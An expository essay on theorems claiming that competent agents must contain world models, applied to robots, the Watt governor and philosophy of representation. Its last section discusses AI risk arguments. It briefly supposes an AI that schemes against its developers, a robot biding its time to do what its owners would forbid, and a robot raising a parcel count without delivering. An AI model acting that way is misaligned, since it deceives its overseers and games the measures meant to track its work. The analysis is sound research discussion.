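If m is large, low regret forces w to be small. If m is close to zero, the bet is nearly a coin toss and a wrong choice costs almost nothing. Nayebi therefore picks a margin γ, assumes nothing about the agent's choices on bets with m below γ, and applies the formula to the rest. If the average regret over all transitions and all values of k is at most δ̄, then

average |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

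where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

With n = 100 tries, an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, the first two terms are 0.17 and 0.03, so the bound is about 0.20 plus the last term, which is about 0.035 with the constants in the proof. We can choose whichever margin gives the best bound, because the margin is not a property of the agent. A margin of 0.13 lowers the sum of the first two terms to 0.18.

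An agent can also have low average regret while knowing nothing about its environment. In an environment with 50 states, the probabilities of the possible next states after any action add up to 1, so they average 0.02. Consider a robot that carries out the tries but always commits to "at most k", whatever the transition. It chooses wrongly only when k is below the typical number of successes, and for most transitions that number is small. Its average regret is provably always below 0.02, although it has no information about the environment. An observer would estimate every transition probability as zero and be off by 0.02 on average. The theorem still holds, but it is informative only when average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. Nayebi's results on partial observability exclude constant strategies of this kind by requiring enough clear bets on each side, but the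 theorem for fully observed environments has no such condition.

A bound on the average error also doesn't show which transitions the agent knows. The certificates of Lu and colleagues do, because they test one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumes competence may therefore recover the wrong model.

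### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

Suppose a robot can go from a corridor to a hall through either of two doors, and each door opens on half of all attempts. In one building, the doors share a power supply that fails half the time, independently at each attempt. In another, a bolt blocks one of the two doors at each attempt, chosen at random. If the robot tries the left door and it sticks, the right door would have opened in the building with the bolt but not in the one with the shared power supply.

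Both buildings have the same transition probabilities, so any policy does equally well in both, on every goal. A robot can therefore be optimal without knowing which building it is in, and an observer cannot tell from its choices. Nayebi proves the general point with an equivalent example. Answering questions about what would have happened requires a model of the hidden causes and of how they connect the outcomes of different actions. The exception is an environment in which every action has only one possible outcome, because the transition probabilities then also determine what would have happened.

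This limit has nothing to do with randomising or with average regret. It applies equally to the perfect agents of the original theorem.

### Agents that cannot see the state

Suppose the robot's sensors fail completely, so that it never knows which room it is in. Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomising agents still holds. The robot has no deadline, so it can commit to a result and then move at random. It will eventually try the lab door from the office 20 times. The number of successes has the same distribution as for a robot that can see, so moving at random is optimal, and the robot needs knowledge only to make its first commitment.

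Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and points out that it depends heavily on the goals, which refer to the real rooms, so the robot can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and every room looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the doors and its choices would reveal nothing about them. The result might also fail under time pressure, because wandering at random is slow. The blind robot cannot learn from experience how often the door opens, since it never observes the outcome of an attempt. It could meet the theorem's standard only if a designer had supplied that information or the robot had been very lucky.

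Nayebi uses goals about observations. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observations that might follow, and the agent bets on whether one of them will. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the answer is clear. But such bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Suppose a lift either works all day or is broken all day, and the robot does not yet know which. The robot should bet the same way whether the probability that the lift works is 0.6 or 0.9.

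To recover the probability itself, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K evenly spaced chances. The mean squared error of the recovered predictions is then at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret over these choices. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07 if the average regret is 0.001, and at most about 0.21 if it is 0.02.

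*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) assumes instead that the environment can be reset to its starting conditions. The original proof relied on repeating the same transition many times, which is difficult when an observer cannot tell whether the hidden state is the same as before. With resets, the observer can recreate a history and query the agent from the same point again. Goyal and Yadav conclude that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations.

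Waiting for an exact repeat can take a very long time. A history of ten observations, each with a probability of one half, comes up about once in a thousand resets. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

### What memory must keep apart

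An agent that cannot see the state has to rely on its memory. Suppose the robot hears a chime whenever it enters the lab, but the office and the store look the same to it. The lab door opens with probability 0.8 from the store and 0.35 from the office, and the robot has to bet on whether its next attempt will produce a chime. If its memory is the same after a history that led to the store and after one that led to the office, it has to bet the same way in both cases. If the two histories are equally common, its best strategy is to always bet on the chime. That is the right bet in the store, but in the office it wins with probability 0.35 instead of 0.65, a relative regret of 0.46. The average relative regret across the two histories is 0.23.

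Nayebi proves that this holds in general. Suppose that, with probability q, the evaluation draws two histories that the memory merges, along with a bet whose best answer after one history is the opposite of its best answer after the other, each by a margin of at least γ. The average regret is then at least q · c/2, with the same c as before. In the example, γ is 0.15 and the bound is 0.23q. If q is 0.1, a robot that merges the histories has an average regret of at least 0.023, so a robot with an average regret of 0.02 must be keeping some of them apart. Wentworth's regulator, which had to be exactly optimal, kept apart all observations with different posteriors. Nayebi's result allows for mistakes, but it covers only differences that reverse the best answer to a bet. If the lab door opened with probability 0.6 from the office, the robot could bet on the chime in both rooms and would not need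 to remember which one it was in.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) states that, for a given question, a group of histories can be merged into one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if a single action is within ε of the best after every history in the group. Checking pairs of histories is not enough, because one action might suit histories 1 and 2, another 2 and 3, and a third 1 and 3, while no action suits all three.

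The paper applies this idea to language-model agents with a limited number of memory slots. Its method splits a slot only when the data show that the slot's contents require different decisions. On a benchmark of long conversations, it retrieved 83 per cent of the relevant evidence, compared with 66 per cent for a memory organised by description with the same budget.

Even an agent that remembers everything will sometimes choose wrongly if two hidden states fit the same history but require different actions. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates how much worse such an agent must do than one that sees the state. So it matters whether a theorem compares an agent with the best policy that has the same observations or with one that has more information.

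### An agent that is not told which building it is in

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, by Yamin and colleagues, compares the agent with a policy that knows more. In the earlier example, a robot must leave the same room by a different door in each of two buildings. Suppose its only clue is the lobby floor, which is red in one building and blue in the other, and which it sees ten steps before it reaches the room.

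Let ε be the robot's largest absolute shortfall, over all goals and both buildings, compared with the best policy for that building. Let g be the loss from choosing the wrong door, β the discount per step, and t the number of steps to the room. Finally, let ρ be a probability such that every nearly optimal policy is in the room at step t with at least that probability. Yamin and colleagues compare the robot's possible memory states in the room in each building. They use the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If t is the same in both buildings, the distance is at least

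1 − 2ε / (ρ βᵗ g).

With ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.9, β = 0.99, t = 10 and g = 0.5, this is about 0.75. If both buildings are equally likely, an observer who could read the robot's memory in that room could identify the building at least 88 per cent of the time. If the shortfall is about 0.20 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

To illustrate the theorem, Yamin and colleagues trained agents in a small grid where a corridor leads to a junction. The agent has to reach the end of either the upper or lower arm. In half of the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" are swapped, and most of the agents are not told when. After training, Yamin and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict from each agent's internal state at the junction whether the actions were swapped, which guessing would get right half the time.

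| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first visit | Classifier accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but told about the swap | 1.00 | | |

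The agents with memory went into an arm, found out which way the actions worked, and still had that information when they returned to the junction. For the recurrent network that saw only positions, a second program could also use the network's internal state and chosen action to predict the next position. The program's error at the junction was 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when it ignored the internal state. For the agent without memory, using the internal state did not reduce the error.

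The success rates are weaker evidence. Always pressing the same button would succeed half the time, so missing information alone doesn't explain why the agent without memory did worse than that. A recurrent network that was given information about the swap reached only 0.78, so some failures come from training.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to this grid. Nothing in the corridor reveals whether the actions are swapped, so no agent can know on its first visit to the junction. In the lobby example, by contrast, the robot gets the information in time from the colour of the floor. For the grid, the theorem implies that no agent comes close enough to the best policy for each case. On later visits, another assumption fails, because an agent that knew about the swap from the start would never need to come back. The experiment shows that successful agents remember what they have found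 out, but it does not test the bound.

### Tasks force only the distinctions they test

The results on partial observability differ in what an observer can recover because the agent's goals refer to different things. Cifuentes's goals refer to hidden states, so the observer recovers the transition probabilities between those states. In Nayebi's result, the agent bets on observations, so the observer recovers predictions of observations. Nayebi concludes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. This is also why the robot could merge the store and the office when both called for the same bet.

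The same principle limits Nayebi's broader claims, including the claim that tasks which fall into separate blocks select for "informational modularity". The proof applies the memory bound to each block, which shows that an agent with low overall regret must keep the distinctions each block tests, but not that it must keep them in separate parts. A robot that encoded everything it remembered in one large number would satisfy the result. The guarantee for each block also weakens as the number of blocks grows. With five equally common blocks, an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, the robot could still merge histories that need opposite bets in up to 30 per cent of the draws from one block.

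Nayebi also argues that agents facing a mixture of conditions need persistent variables that resemble "functional primitives of emotion". Suppose the lift usually comes on normal days but usually fails when the building is short of power. A robot that has to bet on whether the lift will come must remember which kind of day it is, if its latest observation does not show it. One bit of memory is enough. The proof again uses the memory bound, applied only to pairs of histories from different conditions.

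An emotion influences many activities at once and lasts for some time, but the proof establishes neither property. The robot's bit might affect only its bets about the lift. The robot could even do without a dedicated bit by keeping a log of the day and working out the condition whenever it needs to bet. Nayebi says the claim concerns functional organisation, not feelings, but the theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that an agent must remember the current condition when that condition changes the right decision.

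Two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks must have the same memory states, up to relabelling, if the tasks test every relevant difference and neither agent remembers more than the tasks require. Good performance does not guarantee the second condition, since an agent that records everything can perform just as well.

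## Do the theorems refute the claim that intelligence needs no world model?

The theorems concern the information a competent agent must have about its environment. People who deny that intelligence needs a world model are usually denying a more specific claim, about how a mind or robot works inside or how best to explain what it does.

Brooks rejected a central model but accepted partial ones. Richens and colleagues treat him as the classic opponent of their conclusion, but they state his view more broadly, as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that never learn explicit representations of the world.

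In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that cognition is better explained as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that continuously affect one another, than as a computer that manipulates representations. His main example was the governor of a steam engine. The psychologist François Tonneau counts this proposal among several challenges to the orthodox view of the mind as a representational system.

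Randall Beer, who studies simulated organisms, supplied working examples. In a 2003 study, he used artificial evolution to tune a small neural network that moved an agent left and right beneath falling objects. The agent had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It scanned each object by moving back and forth beneath it before catching or avoiding it. Beer explained this behaviour through the joint dynamics of the network, the body and the object, without positing an inner symbol for "circle" or "diamond".

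Virgo and colleagues list Beer's agents and Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. One such vehicle has nothing inside it but two wires, each connecting a light sensor to the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers towards the lamp.

### How the Watt governor works

James Watt wanted the flywheel of a steam engine to turn at a constant speed. He connected the flywheel to a vertical spindle that had two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage closes the steam valve as the arms rise, which slows the engine, and opens the valve as they fall.

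Let θ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, Ω the spindle's speed in radians per second, l the length of the arms and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms hinge at the spindle and weigh little compared with the balls, they settle at a steady speed where

cos θ = g / (lΩ²).

For arms 40 centimetres long, the angle is 40 degrees at 54 revolutions per minute, 52 degrees at 60 and 59 degrees at 66.

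Van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor that does the same job in steps. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the target. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the necessary change, adjusts the valve and starts again. Such a machine would need internal symbols for speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps and, van Gelder argued, no representations.

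Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for one to represent the other. The two do not even correlate properly, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Most importantly, he thought that angle and speed are "both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", and that this relationship is too subtle for the concept of representation.

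The philosopher William Bechtel answered these points in 1998 in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user, another part of the system that relies on it to do its job. The valve cannot respond directly to the speed of the flywheel, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn that speed into an angle, which a linkage can pass on to the valve. An explanation can therefore rely on the angle standing in for the speed without using the word "representation".

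The requirement that a representation have a user also answers the objection about correlation. To the objection about the lag, Bechtel replies that a representation can be wrong. He borrows an example from Ruth Millikan's work, in which an instrument for detecting radiation leaks still represents leaks even if it has only ever given false alarms. He also sees no conflict between representing a quantity and helping to change it.

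Bechtel argues persuasively that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's present speed, but his notion of representation is modest, and he admits that the governor is not a particularly interesting case. A world model would also have to predict how the speed would change if the valve opened further. The governor could therefore have a representation in Bechtel's sense without having a world model.

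### Which theorems apply to the governor

The internal model principle does not apply to the governor, because the governor leaves a steady error. Suppose the linkage holds the valve half open when the arms are at 52 degrees. An engine that needs half the steam then runs at 60 revolutions per minute. Under a heavier load, the engine needs more steam, so the arms must hang lower, which happens only at a lower speed. The governor is like the proportional controller in the lab, which also needed an error to keep working.

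The abstract version of the principle, as Baltieri and colleagues state it, also assumes that the controller runs by itself once the system is on target. The governor doesn't meet this assumption when the load varies, because its arms have to keep reacting to the engine's speed. The theorem about many goals doesn't apply either, since the governor has a single goal, which the linkage fixes. Someone who watched the governor and knew that it worked could infer that closing the valve slows the engine, but not by how much.

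Virgo and colleagues' theorem can apply to the governor. Suppose the load follows a fixed cycle, the governor keeps the speed between 54 and 66 revolutions per minute, and an observer records the system at regular intervals. The observer can interpret each state of the arms as a belief that the speed is within a certain range. The lag that van Gelder emphasised only widens the ranges, because the same angle can occur at several speeds. These beliefs change as the arms move, so the model is less trivial than a doorstop's. But the observer still has to supply the description of how the engine responds to steam.

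In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg gave the governor a more detailed interpretation of this kind, using active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce prediction error. They wrote down a model of the steam engine for the governor and derived equations in which the governor's arms and valve reduce prediction error. They regard this model as an observer's description rather than something the governor contains. They argue that since almost any system allows such a description, it may explain little about cognition.

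Virgo and colleagues are more hopeful about reconciling the two sides. They write that their models "arise from the dynamics rather than being invoked to explain them", and suggest that models and dynamical coupling are two aspects of the same thing. This weakens van Gelder's argument from coupling, because the coupling makes the interpretation possible. It doesn't affect his argument from explanation, because anyone who knows the equations for the arms, the valve and the engine can predict their behavior without attributing beliefs to them.

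### When the robot cannot look first

The theorem about many goals is a more serious challenge to Brooks. His principle that the world is its own best model works well if a robot can sense whatever it needs to know when it needs it. The delivery robot's sensors can show which room it is in, but not that the lab door opens on 35 per cent of attempts, because before an attempt the door is shut. The robot could find this out by trying the door many times, but the goals in the proof require it to commit to a result with its first move, so it must already contain whatever it needs to know about the door.

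How much this matters depends on how much time the robot has. Suppose it has to get from the office to the lab and knows only which door leads there. If it has 20 steps, it can keep trying that door and will succeed with probability 0.9998, so its ignorance hardly matters. If it has only two steps, it should try the store door first, but it doesn't know that, and its relative regret is about 24 per cent. Brooks's approach suits tasks in which the robot can easily correct its mistakes, which include many everyday tasks.

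Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could have forced animals to choose well without repeated attempts. To do this, an animal would need a world model, which could then support many other mental abilities. They offer this as an alternative to theories that trace those abilities to uncertain resources or complex social lives. The conjecture is reasonable, but their theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not apply to environments where the agent can die.

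The theorem also holds regardless of how an agent works internally or how it acquired its policy. It can therefore apply to the many successful agents that come from model-free training, in which the agent learns what to do without a separate component that predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of these agents has largely supported Brooks, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit world models and that some even plan.

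"General agents contain world models" concludes that there is "no model-free path to general agents". The phrase can mislead, because the theorem does not rule out producing a general agent by model-free training. It implies that such an agent's policy will contain the information for a world model, even though nobody designed the agent to have one.

### Robots with the same policy

Information in a policy need not take the form of a model that the agent uses. In the earlier goals, the robot has to try the lab door 20 times and commit beforehand to "at most k successes" or "more than k". One robot, the planner, stores the number 0.35 and calculates which result is more probable. Another robot has a list of answers, with "more than k" for k from 0 to 6 and "at most k" for k from 7 to 19.

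Both robots make the same choices, so Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the same probability from both. In a sense, the list records the probability, since seven of its 20 answers are "more than k" and 7/20 is 0.35, but the robot with the list never counts the answers. When it receives the goal with k = 7, it looks up one entry, and the other 19 have no effect on what it does.

Richens and colleagues accept this limitation, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows.

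The list can be short. There are six combinations of room and door, so 120 answers cover every goal of this kind with 20 tries. The robot also needs a few simple rules for returning to the right room and trying the door again. Brooks could have accepted a robot like this, because it has no central model and never plans.

One might reply that a general agent faces too many goals to store in a list. There are about a million possible patterns of success and failure in 20 tries. If each goal requires the robot to commit to one of two such patterns, there are about 550 billion different goals, so a robot with limited memory would need a more compact way of choosing than a list.

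But a shorter way does not have to involve a model. The lab door sticks more often than it opens, so the pattern with fewer successes is always more probable. Always choosing that pattern therefore gives the best answer to all 550 billion goals, and this rule would work just as well if the door opened on 10 per cent of attempts.

The rule fails if the patterns can have different lengths. To choose between 8 successes in a row and 20 failures in a row, the robot has to weigh successes against failures. It could give each failure 1 point and each success 2.44 points, and choose the pattern with the lower total. It would then choose eight successes, which score 19.5, over 20 failures, but not nine successes, which score 21.9. The number 2.44 is log 0.35 / log 0.65, so the door's probability can be calculated from it. This robot stores the information in a single number and uses it for every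 choice, although the number is not a probability and the robot never predicts what the door will do.

An agent with limited memory and sufficiently varied goals has good reason to store something equivalent to a world model, so very general agents probably store one. However, this argument assumes limited memory, which the theorem does not assume, and the stored information may not look like a table of transition probabilities.

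### Probing a network's activations

To learn what a neural network contains, researchers usually look inside it. They often train a second program, called a probe, to predict some feature of the environment, such as the position on a game board, from the network's activations (the signals inside it as it processes an input). They may then alter the activations and check whether the network behaves as if the board had changed.

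Richens and colleagues point out several advantages of using the agent's policy instead of a probe. Their procedure works when the agent's internals are inaccessible, and it recovers how the environment changes, whereas probes usually recover only its present state. The procedure is also the same for every agent and environment that meet the theorem's assumptions, so if it returns 0.35 for one building and 0.55 for another, the difference must come from the agents. Differences between probe results are harder to attribute to the agents, because researchers train each probe for a particular agent, and the probe may itself have learned part of the model it seems to find.

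On the other hand, an agent can have a good model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If a robot has the correct probability for every door but makes planning mistakes, it may fail so many goals that the theorem guarantees nothing, though a probe might still find the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. But the activations on any one occasion may not encode the whole model. When the robot with the list receives the goal with k = 7, it retrieves only the answer "at most 7", and its activity at that moment contains no estimate of 0.35. The estimate depends on the answers it would give to other goals, which are in its stored list. In a neural network, the corresponding information could be spread across the fixed connections, and a probe that reads the activations on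 a single occasion might find very little of it.

Changing an agent's internals can provide evidence that it uses a world model, which the theorem does not. If someone changes the planner's stored number from 0.35 to 0.55, the planner switches to "at most k" at k = 11 instead of k = 7, and its other choices involving the lab door shift to match. To get the same effect on this series of goals in the robot with the list, someone would have to change four separate answers, and its answers for other goals would stay the same.

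Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circularity because, in their view, requiring an agent to respond correctly to such changes amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes the correct response, but it doesn't apply to an experimenter who changes the activations and observes the result, since the agent may fail the test.

### Beliefs fitted to choices

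A defender of Brooks might suspect that the recovered model is only an observer's description of the agent. That suspicion is justified for the beliefs that Savage's theorem assigns to an agent with orderly preferences. Those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment.

For example, suppose a designer mistakenly tells the planner that the lab door opens with probability 0.7. The planner then commits to "more than k" up to k = 13. Its choices are consistent, and an analyst would correctly conclude that it believes the probability is 0.7. But at k = 10 it commits to more than 10 successes, which happens only about 5 per cent of the time. An analysis that checks only for consistency would not detect this error.

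Richens and colleagues require success in the real environment, and a robot that acts on 0.7 does not meet that standard. They add that Savage's approach requires a complete ranking of actions, while a policy gives only the agent's first choice. The approach also relies on strong assumptions about rationality that most current AI systems do not satisfy. Such theorems usually concern immediate outcomes, for which an optimal agent need not know the transition probabilities.

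The same argument could help theories in psychology and neuroscience that assume agents have world models. Richens and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead assume competence and derive the model from it, which they consider easier to defend because competence is measurable. The derivation would show that a person's or animal's dispositions to act contain the information in the model, but most of these theories assume more than that.

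### What makes something a representation

Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions that could separate the planner from the list. John Haugeland, whose account van Gelder followed, held that a system needs representations when it must deal with things that are not always present to it. The governor does not meet this condition. If the belt between the flywheel and the spindle breaks, the arms drop and the valve opens fully, however fast the engine is running. Bechtel could say that the arms now misrepresent the speed, but they cannot track it, even briefly, without the connection.

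Bechtel accepts that some tasks may require more than the governor has. He cites Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, who call a task "representation hungry" if it involves objects and events that are not present, as long-range planning does. The goals in Richens and colleagues' proof fit this description, because the robot has to commit before any of the attempts take place. The theorem is therefore strongest for the kind of task that critics of van Gelder expected to require representations.

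In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain what it does in the system that makes it one. He calls this the job description challenge. In his view, a state that only responds to one thing and triggers another is a relay, and he would probably classify the governor's arms that way. He also rejected tacit representations, which are supposed to consist only in how a system is disposed to behave. He accepted as representations the internal maps and simulations that a system uses in place of the things they depict.

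| | Governor's arms | List of answers | Planner's stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it carries information about | Engine speed | How often the door opens | How often the door opens |
| What uses it | The valve | The robot, one answer at a time | The calculation behind every choice that involves the door |
| Can it be wrong? | Yes, when the speed changes | Yes, if the door changes | Yes, if the door changes |
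| Does it work before the robot or governor meets the thing itself? | No | Yes | Yes |

The planner uses its number to work out what would probably happen, then acts on the result. The list also works before the robot reaches the door, so Haugeland's condition does not distinguish it from the planner's number. The difference is in how the robot uses the information. A single answer in the list is closer to an instruction than to a description of the door. The pattern across the answers does describe the door, but nothing inside the robot uses that pattern.

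The theorem's conclusion, that one can recover a model from the policy, is therefore closest to the tacit representation that Ramsey rejected. Meeting his challenge would require evidence about how the agent produces its choices. The robot that gives 2.44 points to each success is a harder case. The number describes the door's reliability, and the robot uses it in every comparison but not to simulate anything. Philosophers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether to call the number a representation.

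The theorem also shows little about error, because an agent that meets its standard can have a badly inaccurate model only of transitions too rare to affect its choices. Yet an internal model is often most useful for explaining behaviour when it is wrong, as with the planner that believes the probability is 0.7. The version of the theorem that recovers an agent's own model can reveal such errors, but it assumes that the agent has an internal model, which is what Brooks and van Gelder dispute.

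### Agents that learn as they go

A robot new to a building does not know how reliable the doors are. If a goal requires it to commit immediately, it has to guess, so it fails the theorem's standard on its first day. It may still do its job very well by trying the doors, remembering which ones stick and improving its routes. The theorem does not imply that this robot had a world model when it arrived.

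Richens and colleagues expect many real agents to face environments too complex for them to learn a model in advance. Such agents have no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks, so the researchers conclude that they will need to do some learning while acting. This is close to Brooks's view that robots should keep going back to the world for information.

But learning also requires the robot to remember what it has learned. Herbert remembered nothing for more than three seconds, so it could not learn how often a door opens from attempts made a minute apart. Once a robot that does remember its attempts handles the theorem's goals well, the theorem applies to it as it does to any other agent.

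The objection therefore continues to hold only if the robot never reaches that point. For example, the doors might change so often that old attempts are a poor guide to new ones. The theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it does not cover such a building. A robot could work there by reacting quickly and trying again, and it would gain little from remembering how the doors behaved last week.

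### Which denials survive

The theorems clearly do not refute the claim that some successful agents have no world model. The governor, Herbert and the bacterium that returns to its resting activity are examples. Beer's agents also have only one task, so the theorem about many goals does not apply to them. An observer's ability to attribute beliefs to these systems does not refute the claim either, because the claim is compatible with such descriptions.

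The theorem also does not refute Brooks's claim that intelligence needs no central model, even for very general agents. A robot with a list could satisfy the theorem without a central model. Limited memory makes this less plausible as the goals become more varied, but whether a particular agent consults a central model is an empirical question about its internal workings.

For agents and environments that meet their assumptions, Richens and colleagues disproved the claim that an agent could be good at a wide range of long tasks, including ones that require an early commitment, while its policy contains no information about how its environment works. Brooks probably never held this view, since his robots' rules depended on facts about the rooms they worked in. For example, Herbert's rule of turning left after going south through a door would have been useless in many other buildings.

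Brooks argued that complete models are impossible to obtain, and took this as a reason to build robots without them. Richens and colleagues instead conclude from the theorem that where agents cannot learn an accurate model, they cannot be reliably competent at long and varied tasks either. The two positions are compatible if agents have limited goals. Such agents can ignore rare transitions, so their models may be sparse, much like the partial models that Brooks accepted.

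Van Gelder's claim is the least affected, because it concerns which concepts best explain cognition. A proof that someone could compute transition probabilities from an agent's choices does not show that those probabilities explain the choices. They do explain the planner's choices, since the planner uses them in its calculation. But each choice made by the robot with the list is explained by an entry in the list, and the door's probability only helps explain why the list has those entries.

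## What can the theorems support in arguments about goal-directed AI?

Many arguments about the dangers of AI try to show that training is likely to produce a particular kind of system, such as one that schemes against its developers. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, points out that these arguments usually rely on informal counts of the possible systems, and hopes that theorems will eventually replace these counts. The results on competent agents look like a start because they show what an agent must know, given how well it performs, but a system that schemes also needs a way of planning and goals of its own.

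### From competence to a planner

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) sets out a research programme to work out what kinds of agents evolution, training or markets tend to produce. A single theorem may answer only part of that question. For example, one argument concludes that agents with internal state should be Pareto optimal over several utility functions, meaning that no other strategy does better by one function without doing worse by another. Wentworth notes that we can infer very little from this about world models or internal architecture. The argument also shows only that other strategies are worse, so it needs the further assumption that some process weeds them out. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has a similar gap, because it covers agents that are already competent and does not address how likely training is to produce them.

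Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a proof or disproof of a stronger claim. The claim is that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Each would be a largely separate part that interacts with the rest of the system through a narrow interface.

Readers of the post suggested counterexamples. A computer running a script that exploits a security flaw could take over many other machines without modelling or planning anything, but its steering is not robust, because it would stop succeeding once someone patched the flaw. A harder case is a computer that sends out simple robots every day and copies the ones that collected the most of some resource the day before. It slowly changes its surroundings, yet it has no obvious world model or planner. Engineers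 could speed it up by training a model to predict how well each robot design will do and searching for the design with the best prediction. The system would then have an easily identified world model and planner, but they would be there for speed, since the slower system also worked.

Alex Flint argued in the comments that modelling and planning can be impossible to separate. Flint described an agent that keeps sampling new world models and adjusting its plan against them, without storing a best model or an overall set of beliefs. In the long run it arrives at the same plan as an agent that models first and then plans, though it generally needs more computation. Flint thought it would be very interesting if someone could show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

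Altair's working definition of agent structure has three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values. A policy can do well on easy tasks without all three. In a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" always works. Look-up tables are another problem, because any policy can be written as a table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows. Altair therefore suggests limiting the length of a policy's description, and looks for a formula for the minimum degree of agent structure, given this length, the running time and the shortfall from ideal performance.

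No such formula exists yet. Altair writes that the idea is not even a conjecture, because most of its terms still lack definitions, and *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Some policies may also turn out to perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure.

One of the theorems Altair hoped for is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their environment. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this a year later. However, the robot that chooses from a list of answers satisfies their theorem without having any of Altair's three parts.

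### From a planner to goals of its own

Even a theorem that guaranteed that an agent contains a planner would not establish what the agent's own goals are. In the result about many goals, someone else supplies each goal. The delivery robot will go to the lab in the morning and stay away from it in the afternoon if those are its errands, and its success at both is no evidence that it prefers either.

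A robot might run errands because its program does nothing else, or because it wants to keep operating until it can do something its owners would forbid. If two robots with these different motives make the same choices on every goal in the test, an observer recovers the same door probabilities from both.

Altair makes the related point that an agent with a single standing goal can score well by one utility function while pursuing another that is similar enough. Suppose an employer wants parcels to reach the lab, and a scanner at the lab counts them. A robot that pursues deliveries and one that pursues a high count behave alike as long as delivering is the only way to raise the count. If someone leaves the scanner in the office, the second robot can raise the count without going anywhere. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, can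 fully determine an agent's reward only from its optimal behaviour in several environments. In this example, those environments would have to include buildings with the scanner in different places.

*Behavior versus structure* argues that agent structure is what makes a system dangerous, because agent-like structure carries over to new inputs, whereas agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not. World knowledge alone does not determine how a system will behave on new inputs, since the two robots can know the building equally well and still act differently when the scanner moves.

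### What "no model-free path" rules out

Richens and colleagues' phrase "no model-free path" applies to policies, not to training methods. But they also argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free training and favours systems with an explicit model. The theorem does undermine the hope that model-free training could avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. It does not show that learning this with an explicit model is more efficient, so the advantages they list for explicit models, such as needing less experience, need separate support.

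The theorem implies that any training method needs a source for the information that the robot's choices reveal. If the lab door opens on 35 per cent of attempts, estimating that probability with a typical error of 0.01 requires about 2,300 attempts. A method that reliably produces robots whose choices reveal the probability this accurately, whatever the door is like, needs about that much experience or a substitute, such as the designer's knowledge or experience with other doors of the same make.

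Richens and colleagues infer limits on strong AI from the same connection, although the theorem itself doesn't limit how competent an agent can be or how much it can know. They conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which is difficult because real environments are open, complex and only partly predictable. The difficulty depends on the range of tasks, because agents with limited goals can ignore rare transitions. People's difficulties with modelling are also a poor guide to what machines can learn. Richens and colleagues themselves cite AI systems that solve prediction problems in domains that people cannot yet model.

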